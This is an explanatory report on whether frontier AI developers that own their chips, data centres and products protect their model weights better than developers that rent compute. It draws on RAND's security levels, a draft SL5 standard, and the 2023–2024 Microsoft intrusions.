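# Whether owning the full stack improves the security of frontier model weights

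## Model weights, security levels and who owns which layer

A large language model consists largely of numbers called model weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's restrictions. This makes the weights a target for thieves, especially at frontier developers, the companies whose models match or exceed the most capable of their day.

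Developers differ in how much of the stack around their model weights they own. Google designs AI chips, runs data centres and sells products that use its own models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rents most of its computing power from other companies. It is unclear which arrangement protects weights better. One view is that ownership helps because fewer outside companies have access to the machines. Another is that a large firm with many products, employees and customers gives attackers more possible ways in. A third is that isolating the machines and having technical proof of what they run matter more than who owns them. No published study appears to compare the two arrangements directly, so the evidence for each view has to come from security standards, technical reports and incidents.

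### What a thief gains

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, makes the case for guarding weights before anything else. Weights combine every expensive ingredient of a model: the computing power for training (a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra), the training data and the improvements in method. Rebuilding the weights would require all of these again, but a thief with the file needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it, at an estimated 2024 cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments models read and write). The thief might be able to infer the architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, from the weights themselves.

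A theft is also very hard to undo. A developer that serves its model over the internet can monitor requests, block accounts and withdraw the model, but it can't do any of this with a stolen copy. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the thief can run the model at once and fine-tune it (train it further for a new purpose) without doing any research. Once a model is public, guarding any particular copy has no value. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press coverage of a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral in 2024.

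Frontier model weights are harder to steal because the files are so large. RAND estimated that frontier models take up terabytes of storage and expected them to grow. Sending a single terabyte over a connection that carries one megabyte per second takes about eleven and a half days, which gives a monitoring team time to notice. Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich also note in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that nobody can memorise such a file or dictate it over the telephone. Ideas are easier to leak. Experts at a RAND workshop told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an insight as important as the attention mechanism, the design at the core of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A developer can also keep weights on servers and off every laptop,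 which removes whole classes of attack, but it can't confine ideas in the same way because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

For its 2024 framework, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists, and reviewed past attacks. It identified 38 attack vectors, or distinct methods that help an attacker reach and steal the weights, in nine categories. Some are mundane, such as exploiting unpatched software, cracking passwords or finding a less secure copy of the weights. Others work through people (bribery, extortion, a spy who applies for a job) or through suppliers whose equipment or code the developer uses. Side-channel attacks infer secrets from a machine's power draw or electromagnetic emissions. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38, and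 some cost very little. RAND cites a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device.

RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and matched each with a security level (SL1 to SL5). Each class has all the abilities of the weaker ones. The figures below come from the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Example of what the level must stop |
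|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur (OC1) | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | A hacker who fires the same attack at random targets |
| SL2 | Professional opportunist (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A skilled group's low-priority attempt |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has far fewer resources but legitimate access | A disgruntled employee who copies the weights |
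| SL4 | Leading cyber institution, standard operation (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | A routine operation by a foreign intelligence agency |
| SL5 | Top cyber institution, top-priority operation (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | One of the few operations that a leading state ranks highest |

RAND asked the experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, against an average technology company with SL1 defences. It used these scores to assign defences to security levels, adding each countermeasure at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector it addresses. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for state operations, so a company that plans only against criminals could overlook them.

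The requirements rise steeply with each security level (SL). At SL2, weights must stay on servers. SL3 adds a programme against insiders who misuse their legitimate access, and a smaller attack surface, meaning fewer points where an attacker could try to get in. SL4 requires hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and confidential computing, a technique meant to hide a running program even from the machine's operator. At SL5, stored weights must be on a completely isolated network, and hardware and software must come from the developer or an extremely reliable source. SL3 requires two independent security layers, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight.

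RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. Off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and a developer would probably need help from the national security community to put all the SL5 measures in place. A later design comes closer to SL5 for specialized uses. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, operators could build these data centers today with proven technologies for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects. They would have to accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, which would hardly be workable for a mass-market chatbot.

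The levels are based on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND offers the levels as a rough calibration and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its finding that extra effort against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another is firmer, and it matters a great deal for ownership. Designing its own chips does little to protect a company against a bribed engineer, and the company can still lose the weights through a poorly guarded copy on a partner's machines even if it vets its engineers well.

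### The layers of the stack and their owners

The TechTalks trade article *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* (2026) divides the AI industry into four layers: chips, the data centres and cloud servers that house them, models, and applications. For security, it helps to treat cloud software as a separate layer from the data centres, because the programs that assign work to machines and keep customers apart have their own administrators and flaws. The full stack then consists of chips, data centres, cloud software, the model and the products that use it. Weights are exposed to nearly all of these layers. The data centre stores them, the cloud software moves them, the chips hold them in memory while the model runs, and the products pass strangers' requests to the model. An integrated firm develops a frontier model and owns most of these layers, while a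 renting developer builds its frontier model mainly on chips or data centres that belong to others.

The public estimates of who owns the computing power come from *AI Chip Owners*, a data project by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. It relies on company disclosures, analysts and press reports, and counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. By that count, most frontier developers do not own the chips they use.

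Chip design is changing faster. According to IBM's *The great AI chip rush*, Meta and Microsoft have custom chip programmes, and Anthropic is reportedly exploring one. In June 2026 OpenAI unveiled its first chip, Jalapeño, which it developed with the chip company Broadcom to run finished models (inference). Volume production will not ramp up until 2027, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip*.

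TechTalks names Google as the only company native to every layer of the stack. In Constellation Research's *Google Cloud, AWS, Microsoft Azure*, Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, similarly calls his company the only provider with its own products across the entire stack.

The table describes the situation in mid-2026, but includes news of OpenAI's chip up to September. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, now belongs to SpaceX. Epoch AI and TechTalks list SpaceXAI as xAI.

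| Firm | Chips | Data centres and cloud | Model | Products | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Own design (TPU); Broadcom is the vendor | Owns; rents part to customers | Gemini | Search, Workspace, Gemini app | Epoch AI for chips and data centres; TechTalks for the rest |
| Microsoft | Own design (Maia) | Owns; rents some from smaller clouds | MAI and Phi, behind the frontier; stake in OpenAI | Windows, Microsoft 365 | IBM for chips; Epoch AI for data centres; TechTalks for the rest |
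| Amazon | Own design (Trainium, Inferentia) | Owns; rents part to customers | In-house models, less advanced than Google's or Meta's; stake in Anthropic | Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers outside models | TechTalks for chips and stake; Epoch AI for data centres and models; Constellation Research for products |
| Meta | Own programme | Probably owns most of what it uses; rents some; will share one large site | Muse Spark | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | IBM for chips; Epoch AI for data centres; TechTalks for the rest |
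| SpaceXAI | Owns most of what it uses; TechTalks mentions no design of its own | Owns most; shares some sites; rents capacity to Anthropic | Grok | Grok, the coding assistant Cursor | Epoch AI for ownership; TechTalks for the rest |
| OpenAI | Own design with Broadcom, not yet in volume; rents the rest | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | GPT | ChatGPT | OpenAI and TechRadar for its chip; Epoch AI for rentals; TechTalks for the rest |
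| Anthropic | Rents most; reportedly plans to buy TPUs and is exploring its own chip | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google, also from SpaceX; custom sites with Fluidstack | Claude | Claude, also through other firms' clouds | Epoch AI for rentals, TPUs and products; IBM for its own chip; TechTalks for the rest |

Ownership is a matter of degree in every row. Google comes closest to owning the whole stack, but it does not manufacture its own chips. It designs the TPU in-house, as Epoch AI notes, and Broadcom supplies the hardware. Google also shares its computing capacity among its own AI researchers, its other businesses and outside cloud customers. Microsoft gets some capacity from "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in AI computing, and rents it to its own customers. Meta has no cloud business and rents computing capacity from Google and the neocloud CoreWeave.

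A company can also own one layer and rent the next. OpenAI presented its Jalapeño chip as an extension of its "full-stack platform, from products to models and now to chips", a list that leaves out data centres. ANI's *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026) reports that the chips will go into the facilities of partners such as Microsoft from the end of 2026. OpenAI will then have designed the chip that holds its weights, but another company's staff will run the data centre. Anthropic, by contrast, has a $50 billion partnership with the neocloud Fluidstack for custom data centres in Texas and New York. It also rents from a direct competitor, paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for access to the Colossus supercomputer.

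Most of these firms are moving toward owning more of the stack. S&P Global (2026) describes the parent companies of the three big clouds as using custom chips and their own models to set themselves apart. Security hardly figures among the motives. TechTalks stresses profit margins, and IBM stresses a shortage of computing power. In Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, gave efficiency as the reason for Jalapeño. The trend is therefore weak evidence that the firms expect integration to protect their weights.

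### The question

The question is whether owning a layer lowers the chance that someone steals the weights, given the same attacker and the same spending on security.

The budget has to stay fixed because several of the integrated firms are also among the richest companies in the world. If they suffered fewer thefts, their budgets might explain it just as well as their data centres. The attacker has to stay fixed because the value of ownership may change along RAND's scale. At SL1, RAND counts cloud providers' data centres as a protection and advises companies to rely on existing security products, since home-made ones are more likely to introduce flaws. That advice suits a company that rents its infrastructure, but the supplier limits at SL5 favour owning more of the stack.

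A comparison that assumes the same attacker must also assume the same number of attempts, because RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 2 percent per attempt, an attacker who tries ten times has about an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If owning the full stack halved the risk per attempt, that chance would still be about 10 percent. A firm that attracts twice as many attempts could lose all of that advantage.

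Every firm in the table owns some layers but not all, so comparing whole companies would show little about how ownership affects security. Comparing them layer by layer is more useful because it shows which of the 38 attack vectors ownership closes, which it leaves unchanged and which it opens.

Algorithm theft and distillation are related to weight theft but need separate treatment. Algorithm theft concerns ideas that people can carry in their heads, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give it a separate framework with 44 attack vectors. Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. It is among RAND's 38 attack vectors, but it requires only the answers the model gives to users, not access to the weights.

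## The case that ownership makes the strongest protection possible

The case for ownership is strongest at SL5, where the attacker is a leading state running one of its top-priority operations. Stopping such an attacker requires changes to chips, buildings and staffing. These changes take years, so someone has to order them long before they are urgently needed. A company that owns its chip designs and data centres can order the changes itself, while a tenant has to persuade its suppliers. The owner also has to trust fewer outside organisations with its weights. No single author appears to make this whole argument, but the standards and proposals for SL5 contain most of it.

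### What has to change

RAND's requirements shift from software to hardware at SL4. Where a failure would expose the weights, RAND no longer relies on software guarantees or general-purpose hardware, and it warns that companies may have to set up their data centres differently. SL5 adds formal verification of key hardware, a mathematical proof that each component meets its specification. For SL5, RAND also recommends developing a device similar to a hardware security module (a sealed unit that uses cryptographic keys without revealing them), but with an interface made for machine learning.

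*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a similar device called a secure weight module. It would store the weights and do all computing on them inside one tamper-resistant boundary, run no general-purpose software, and accept only a few kinds of request. The agenda's reason is that today's confidential computing was never meant to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries.

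*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written for the SL5 Task Force, describes the changes in most detail. The task force is a non-profit whose 100-person technical group includes security engineers from frontier developers. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of choosing to do so. Version 0.1 of the standard is a preliminary draft and concentrates on the measures that take longest to prepare. NIST (2026), the US standards body, gave it a slot at a July workshop on AI data centre security, which does not imply endorsement.

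The draft requires AI chips to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the host, the ordinary computer that gives the chip its work. The chip needs a hardware root of trust, a component that holds secret keys and checks that the chip starts only approved software. It also needs attestation, a signed statement that lets a remote party check what software the chip is running. It must be able to block the host from accessing its memory, encrypt its links to other chips and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short, according to Thiergart and colleagues, because their memory isolation depends on a protected area in the host's processor. Commercial chip makers also do not plan for physical attacks.

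The buildings would have to follow the applicable parts of the US government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. The draft bans windows unless safety codes require them. Racks that process the most sensitive models need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold reduction in power. Builders should include protection against leaking signals in the original construction as far as is practical, and security should influence the choice of site. A landlord could hardly add all this to a finished building at one tenant's request.

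Staffing would change as much. Everyone below the highest of five clearance levels, including suppliers' technicians, would need a continuous escort in the protected areas, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. A cloud company whose technicians look after many customers' machines would have to reorganise its maintenance to meet these rules for one customer. The Task Force is unsure whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5 without government help, which neither owners nor tenants can order.

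### Who can order the changes in time

A chip's security features must be in place before tapeout, when its designers send the finished design to be manufactured. Control SA-4 of the draft, which covers purchasing, therefore requires organisations to give their security requirements to chip suppliers during the architecture and design phases. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop and that influence over a supplier's plans "cannot be gained retroactively".

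If a developer raised a new requirement when the draft came out in March 2026, its supplier would have only until the end of 2028, less than three years, to design the feature, manufacture the chips and install them in a suitable building. Manufacturing alone can take a good part of that time, as the wait for volume production of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip shows.

An integrated firm can more easily get security requirements built into its chips. Its security staff can take a requirement directly to the chip designers, and if the two sides disagree, an executive above both can decide. A developer that rents Nvidia chips from a cloud company is two contracts away from the designers, and its request competes with those of other customers, who may care more about speed or price.

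However, SA-4 is a purchasing rule that assumes the developer and the chip supplier are different organisations. It requires the buyer to write the security features into the contract. A related control has the buyer test a sample of the chips before accepting them, to check that the host can't read protected memory, attestation works and the chip rejects unsigned firmware (the low-level software built into a device). The Task Force's technical group also includes companies that rent out data centre space, and its acknowledgements name the head of security at Fluidstack, Anthropic's data centre partner. The standard evidently does not rule out securing rented facilities.

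A contract can achieve more when the customer is large and orders early. A partnership as large as Anthropic's with Fluidstack lets a developer specify walls, shielding and entrances before construction begins. A small customer that rents machines in an existing data centre has to accept what the landlord has built. For lead times, taking part in the design therefore matters more than owning the data centre. Ownership guarantees a place in the design process, while a large customer has to negotiate for one.

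Tenants can also solve some problems without their supplier. According to the draft, an attacker who controls the host could combine many harmless operations on a chip into a sequence that sends the weights out. A chip maker could add firmware that permits only approved sequences, or the developer could merge the operations into larger programs, check that these can't leak the weights and allow nothing else to run. Thiergart and colleagues note that the second approach needs no help from the chip vendor, though it may be more complicated for the developer. Suppliers also add protections for the wider market. Nvidia's Rubin system, for example, offers encryption across a whole rack of chips, according to VentureBeat.

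A contract offers the least protection once the chips and buildings are in use. If a new kind of attack appears, an owner can change its procedures or shut down a site that day, whereas a tenant may have to renegotiate first. If a supplier breaks its promises and a thief gets the weights, the developer can claim damages but can't make the weights secret again. These are better arguments for ownership than the lead times, because placing a large order doesn't solve these problems. Ownership still helps only if the owner notices the problem and is willing to interrupt its own business.

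### Fewer organisations to trust

RAND's requirements for suppliers get stricter as the security level rises. At SL1, a developer reviews the reputation of software before using it, and at SL2 it reviews its suppliers' security. At SL3, suppliers must be about as secure as the developer itself, and monitoring extends to everything the developer buys, including air conditioners. At SL5, RAND calls for strong limits on software and hardware providers, for example "only developed internally or by an extremely reliable source".

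Past attacks show why checking suppliers may not be enough. RAND describes how thieves got into the network of the American retailer Target by first breaking into a heating and ventilation contractor with access to it. In another case, the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, which sold encryption devices, and weakened its products. Customers who checked Crypto AG's reputation would probably have been reassured.

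Removing a supplier reduces the risk only if whoever takes over the work is safer. Suppose a developer has five suppliers, and each independently has a 3 percent chance of letting an attacker in. The chance that at least one lets an attacker in is about 14 percent. If the developer brings the work of three suppliers in-house and its own teams add no risk, the figure falls to about 6 percent. If each new team also has a 3 percent chance of letting an attacker in, the figure stays at about 14 percent. An in-house team could be safer because the developer can vet and monitor it directly, but it could be less safe if it lacks the supplier's experience. RAND advises against home-made security products at SL1 for this second reason.

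A firm that designs its own AI chips can arrange to keep the key that signs their firmware, while a buyer normally has to trust the vendor to guard it. The SL5 draft requires AI chips to accept only firmware signed with the manufacturer's key. Since the firmware operates the chip's other protections, anyone who can sign a malicious version could switch them off. But even large technology companies can fail to protect such keys, and RAND notes that attackers have repeatedly stolen or abused Microsoft's code-signing keys and used them in further attacks.

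Control SA-20 of the SL5 draft comes closest to requiring ownership. It provides for organisations to rebuild critical components or have them custom-made when the supply-chain risk is unacceptable. They must also keep the source code, build scripts and tests to maintain the component later. But the draft lets each organisation decide which components are critical, and a contractor can make the custom component. NIST's explanation of the control also allows organisations to use stricter auditing and tighter access restrictions instead of rebuilding a component.

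RAND's wording also allows a chip from an outside company if that company is an "extremely reliable source", and the level descriptions do not specify how reliable that is. RAND lists the supplier limits among its protections for the network and for sensitive assets other than the weights. For both reasons, these limits are poor evidence that a developer has to own the chips its model runs on.

Even the most integrated firms could not meet a strict "developed internally" rule. Google, one of the most integrated, has other companies manufacture its TPUs. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. They want developers to pass security requirements down through their contractors and to examine even "fourth- and fifth-party suppliers". The US government's Trusted Foundry programme could help with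 some components, but private companies can use it only when they work on government contracts.

Data centres have long supply chains of their own. IAPS recommends that the US Department of Commerce map them and discourage operators from buying components made in China. A firm that owns its buildings has no landlord, but it still buys components from other companies. Using fewer suppliers can also leave it dependent on a single one, which the SL5 draft advises against for critical components.

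Simpler arrangements are probably easier to secure. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), covers only training centres with one tenant and one owner, and warns that adding other ownership models and types of hardware multiplies the security problems. But the tenant and the owner can be different companies, so a developer that rents a whole building would fit this description. An integrated firm would fall outside it if it shared the site with its cloud customers.

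A developer can also rely less on its suppliers without replacing them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that protecting ideas against the most capable states could require compartmentalised supply chains, in which each supplier handles only part of the whole. An Anthropic paper on confidential inference describes the goal of keeping weights secret from the company that runs the machines.

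### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's August 2026 report, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers: A Vertically Integrated Strategy for Security Engineering*, appears to be the best support for this argument. It proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that run trained models and protect them from the most advanced states. RAND wants these facilities to keep the weights, the algorithms and the data that passes through the model secret, and to prevent anyone from altering them.

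Engineers start by strictly partitioning the system, so that an attacker who breaks into one part does not automatically reach the others. Between the parts they place data diodes, hardware links that carry data in only one direction. They commonly build one by putting a light transmitter at one end of an optical fibre and only a receiver at the other. An attacker who takes over all the software at the receiving end still cannot send anything back along that fibre.

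A data diode can't fully protect the weights, because a model has to return answers as well as receive questions. A one-way link for incoming questions stops the weights from leaving by that route, but the answers still need a route out. RAND therefore adds formally verified protocols for exchanges between the separate parts. Engineers specify which messages may cross and prove mathematically that the protocol follows the specification. The proof doesn't show that the specification is safe, so a correct protocol will still deliver an answer containing a hidden piece of the weights if the rules permit it.

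RAND calls its design method "concept-to-circuit". Designers start with the facility's purpose, carry the security requirements down to the electronics, and include only the features needed for that purpose. An ordinary server has many functions that a model never uses, and each could give an attacker a way in. Leaving them out makes the system smaller and easier to verify.

"Vertically integrated" refers to this engineering method, not to who owns the company. The method requires someone to have authority over every layer during design. An integrated firm already has much of that authority, so the report gives the ownership argument some support. But a government agency could have the same authority, as could a developer that rents, if it commissioned a new facility and hired contractors for each layer. An integrated firm that fills its data centres with general-purpose equipment would not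 be following the method, even if it owned all of it.

RAND's view that existing technologies suffice for such facilities also weakens the argument from lead times. If RAND is right, a developer can start without first having years of influence over a chip maker. But RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its claim is a judgement about a design rather than a test result from a working facility.

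The limits that RAND admits are especially awkward for integrated firms. Much of the commercial appeal of owning the full stack is that a company can put one model into many products and update it often, which is difficult with limited connectivity and fixed software. The facilities also protect only models that have finished training. The weights are created in a training centre, and if a copy remains there with weaker protection, a thief can steal that copy instead.

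### Whether owners would use their freedom

An owner that can order SL5 protection may still decide not to. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives two reasons why AI companies spend too little on security. They would suffer only part of the harm from a theft, and a company could fall behind its competitors if it alone spent heavily. Both reasons apply as much to firms that own the full stack as to developers that rent compute.

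There is little evidence so far that owners have done better than renters. Perrigo's TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, describes a study that found all the new US data centres for advanced AI vulnerable. If the study is right, ownership had not made any of them safe from Chinese espionage. But because the finding covers every site, it can't show whether owned sites were harder to attack than rented ones.

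Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, agrees that work on SL5 has to start early. He judged that the United States was years away from being able to protect AI systems from hostile states, and that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a state's highest-priority operations. But he proposes government-owned sites rather than more ownership of the stack by AI companies. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would begin with small pilot sites that run finished models, then lead the construction of full-scale SL5 facilities at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. AI developers, chip makers and cloud companies would help build them, and the government would run them through partnerships like those at its national laboratories. If Google moved its most sensitive weights to such a site, it would be a tenant there, as Anthropic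 would.

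## The case that integrated firms offer attackers more ways in

An integrated firm usually has other businesses besides training models. Google and Microsoft also run email services, rent out cloud servers, and sell software to businesses and consumers. Each business has its own code, administrators and user accounts, and a weakness in any of them could let an attacker into the company. The argument against integration is that the risk from these extra ways in can outweigh the security benefits of owning the chips and buildings.

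Most of these products never handle the model weights, but they put the weights at risk by sharing systems with the machines that do, above all the login system. When someone signs in, the login system typically issues a token that other programs accept as proof of the person's identity. It signs each token with a secret key, so anyone who steals the key can forge tokens and pose as any user the key covers. Using one login system for email, cloud servers and research machines makes accounts easier to manage, but a flaw in it could let an attacker move from a consumer product to the servers that hold the weights. A developer that sells only its models has fewer products from which an attacker could start.

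An integrated firm's other products can also attract attackers who have no interest in AI. A spy agency that breaks into an email service to read diplomats' messages may end up inside a company that also has a frontier model. An integrated firm may therefore face more attempted break-ins as well as having more entry points.

### Counting the ways in

RAND supports part of this argument, noting that different kinds of attack vector "can often act as independent paths toward reaching the weights", so an attacker may need only one. The main theme of SL3 is therefore to cut the attack surface aggressively. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said of persistent attackers that "the attack surface is the vulnerability. Finding a bug there is just a detail." At SL4, the security-critical part of the system has to be small enough for the company to review, monitor and test all of it,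 often by hand. A company could hardly do this for a worldwide email service, so it would have to make sure that the service offered no route to the weights.

The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, can also illustrate the effect of extra paths if *n* is the number of independent paths and *p* is the chance of success on each. If *p* is 2 percent, a company with five paths has about a 10 percent chance of losing its weights, and one with twenty has about a 33 percent chance. These numbers are hypothetical, since no developer appears to have published a count of the paths to its weights and the real probabilities are unknown.

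The calculation also unrealistically treats every path as equally weak. Suppose instead that nineteen of the twenty paths each have a 0.1 percent chance of letting the attacker through, while one forgotten path has a 20 percent chance. The total risk is about 22 percent. Closing fifteen of the strong paths would lower it only to about 20 percent, but making the weak path as strong as the others would lower it to about 2 percent. On this view, breadth matters mainly because a company with more systems is more likely to overlook one.

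The paths are also unlikely to be independent. If all twenty products rely on one login system, and an attacker can get in only by defeating it, the attacker has one 2 percent chance instead of twenty. The total risk is then 2 percent rather than the 33 percent in the simple calculation, although an attacker who succeeds gets into all twenty products. Dependence can also raise the risk. For example, an employee's mailbox may contain nothing useful to an attacker except a password that opens another path.

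Separation changes the result even more. Suppose the weights sit behind an inner barrier that stops nine out of ten attackers who are already inside the company. The risk for the firm with twenty paths falls from 33 percent to about 3 percent, well below the 10 percent for a firm with five paths and no barrier. If the smaller firm builds the same barrier, its risk falls to about 1 percent, and it is again the safer firm. Having more paths is therefore still riskier when both firms have the same protections, but an integrated firm with a barrier can be much safer than a smaller firm without one.

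Renting does not necessarily reduce the number of paths either. A developer with five paths of its own that rents from a cloud company with twenty could end up with twenty-five, which raises the risk to about 40 percent, compared with 33 percent for the integrated firm. Renting is safer only if fewer than fifteen of the cloud company's paths lead to the developer's weights, and at fifteen the risks are equal. A developer that keeps copies of its weights with several cloud companies adds each company's paths to its own.

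### The stolen signing key

In 2023, attackers used a key for consumer accounts to read government email. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a public-private panel that investigated major cyber incidents for the US government. The attackers, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and that investigators linked to China, got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

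Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. Business and government accounts used a newer login system with its own keys, so the stolen key should not have worked on them. But at customers' request, Microsoft had set up a single online service that listed the valid keys for both systems, and it did not adequately update the programming tools that applications used to check tokens. As a result, some applications, including business email, accepted tokens signed with either kind of key, which let the attackers open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

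This is close to what the argument from breadth predicts. Microsoft had two separate login systems and accidentally joined them while trying to make its products more convenient. A company with only one kind of customer would have had no reason to connect them.

Microsoft had also planned to retire the key in March 2021, long before the attack, but delayed doing so. The company changed its consumer keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped changing them altogether after a major cloud outage linked to that process. It had no automatic alert for old keys. RAND wants developers at SL5 to put security well ahead of keeping a service running, which is hard for a company with more than a billion customers, many of whom would immediately notice an outage. A renting developer with a popular chatbot may also be tempted to keep its service running at the expense of security, but it can shut down a system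 without interrupting government email.

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft of the key, but it still did not know how or when the attackers had obtained it when the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review. In September 2023 the company had published an account saying that the attackers probably found the key in a snapshot of a crashed program, which they reached through an engineer's account. Microsoft later admitted that it had found no snapshot containing the key, but it did not correct the public account until March 2024. Customers who relied on the first explanation had no way of knowing that the original weakness might still be open.

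The same group had compromised the engineer's account in an earlier intrusion. In 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a 5G technology company. Microsoft believes that the attackers had compromised an engineer's device there before the purchase. Microsoft then gave the engineer credentials for its corporate network, which let the compromised device connect. In 2021 the attackers captured a token, used it to enter the network as that employee, and looked for information about cloud management and login systems. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion led to the theft of the key but has no direct evidence. Even without that link, the case shows that firms that expand by buying other companies risk bringing in machines that an attacker already controls.

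The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Regular key changes or alerts about old keys would have made the 2016 key useless by 2023. Other cloud providers had controls that could have blocked or detected this kind of attack. Microsoft's breadth created the connection between consumer and business accounts, but a better-run company of the same size could probably have stopped the attackers from using it.

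The case is also a warning for companies that rent. Microsoft's customers could not have prevented the theft of its key, and most could not have noticed the intrusion. The State Department discovered it in June 2023 because it had paid for more detailed logs and written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. The Commerce Department had not bought those logs, so it had none to examine after Microsoft told it about the attack. The Cyber Safety Review Board also notes that cloud companies do not always disclose flaws that they can fix without their customers' help, which makes it harder for customers to judge the risk. A developer that keeps its weights in a rented cloud could have them exposed through the cloud provider's login system, and the provider would hold most of the evidence.

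Customers can still make a cloud provider more secure by noticing intrusions it misses. Microsoft learned of the intrusion only because a customer called. An integrated firm that keeps its weights on its own machines has no customers monitoring those machines, so it needs someone else to check their security.

### The forgotten test account

Microsoft disclosed another intrusion in January 2024, by a group it calls Midnight Blizzard. The US and UK governments say the group belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to Microsoft (2024), the attack began in late November 2023, when the group got into an old test account by password spraying (trying a few common passwords on many accounts).

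Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) reports that the attackers used the test account, which was not part of the company's live systems, to find an old test application that still had elevated access to the corporate network. They created more applications, set up a new user account to approve them, and used the old application to give the new ones access to staff mailboxes. They connected through networks of home internet addresses, which made them harder to distinguish from ordinary users. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024. It first reported that the group had reached a very small percentage of its corporate email accounts, and nearly two months later added that the group had also reached some of its source code and internal systems.

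The attackers belonged to a state intelligence service, but they used a basic gap. The test account did not have multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. RAND lists this protection at SL1, the lowest level, and describes the main concern at SL2 as leaving no "blind spots". Microsoft knew how to protect the account and had protected others, but it missed an account and an application that nobody needed for its current products, like the one weak path among twenty in the calculation above.

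A firm's age may explain this as well as its integration does. Microsoft says its current policy would require multifactor authentication if the same team set up the test account today. Old accounts and permissions build up in any company that has existed for decades, and the most integrated firms tend to be older than developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. An old company that rented everything could have more of these leftovers than a new one that owned its chips and data centres.

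Nothing in the public accounts suggests that either intrusion reached model weights. Microsoft is confident that the 2023 attackers got only into Exchange Online, although the stolen key could also have opened other cloud applications that accepted its tokens. But both groups had enough time to copy very large files. Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and Midnight Blizzard was active for about as long before Microsoft detected it. At one megabyte per second, an attacker could copy about 3.6 terabytes in six weeks. If similar attackers had reached machines that held weights, and nobody had limited or monitored outgoing data, they might have had time to copy a whole model.

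Microsoft has since fixed the specific weaknesses behind the 2023 attack. By early July of that year, it had revoked the stolen key, corrected the software that checked tokens, and replaced its other signing keys with new ones issued from infrastructure it considered safer. It also improved its monitoring and gave more customers access to detailed audit logs. These repairs did not protect the old test account, which Midnight Blizzard broke into a few months later through an unrelated weakness.

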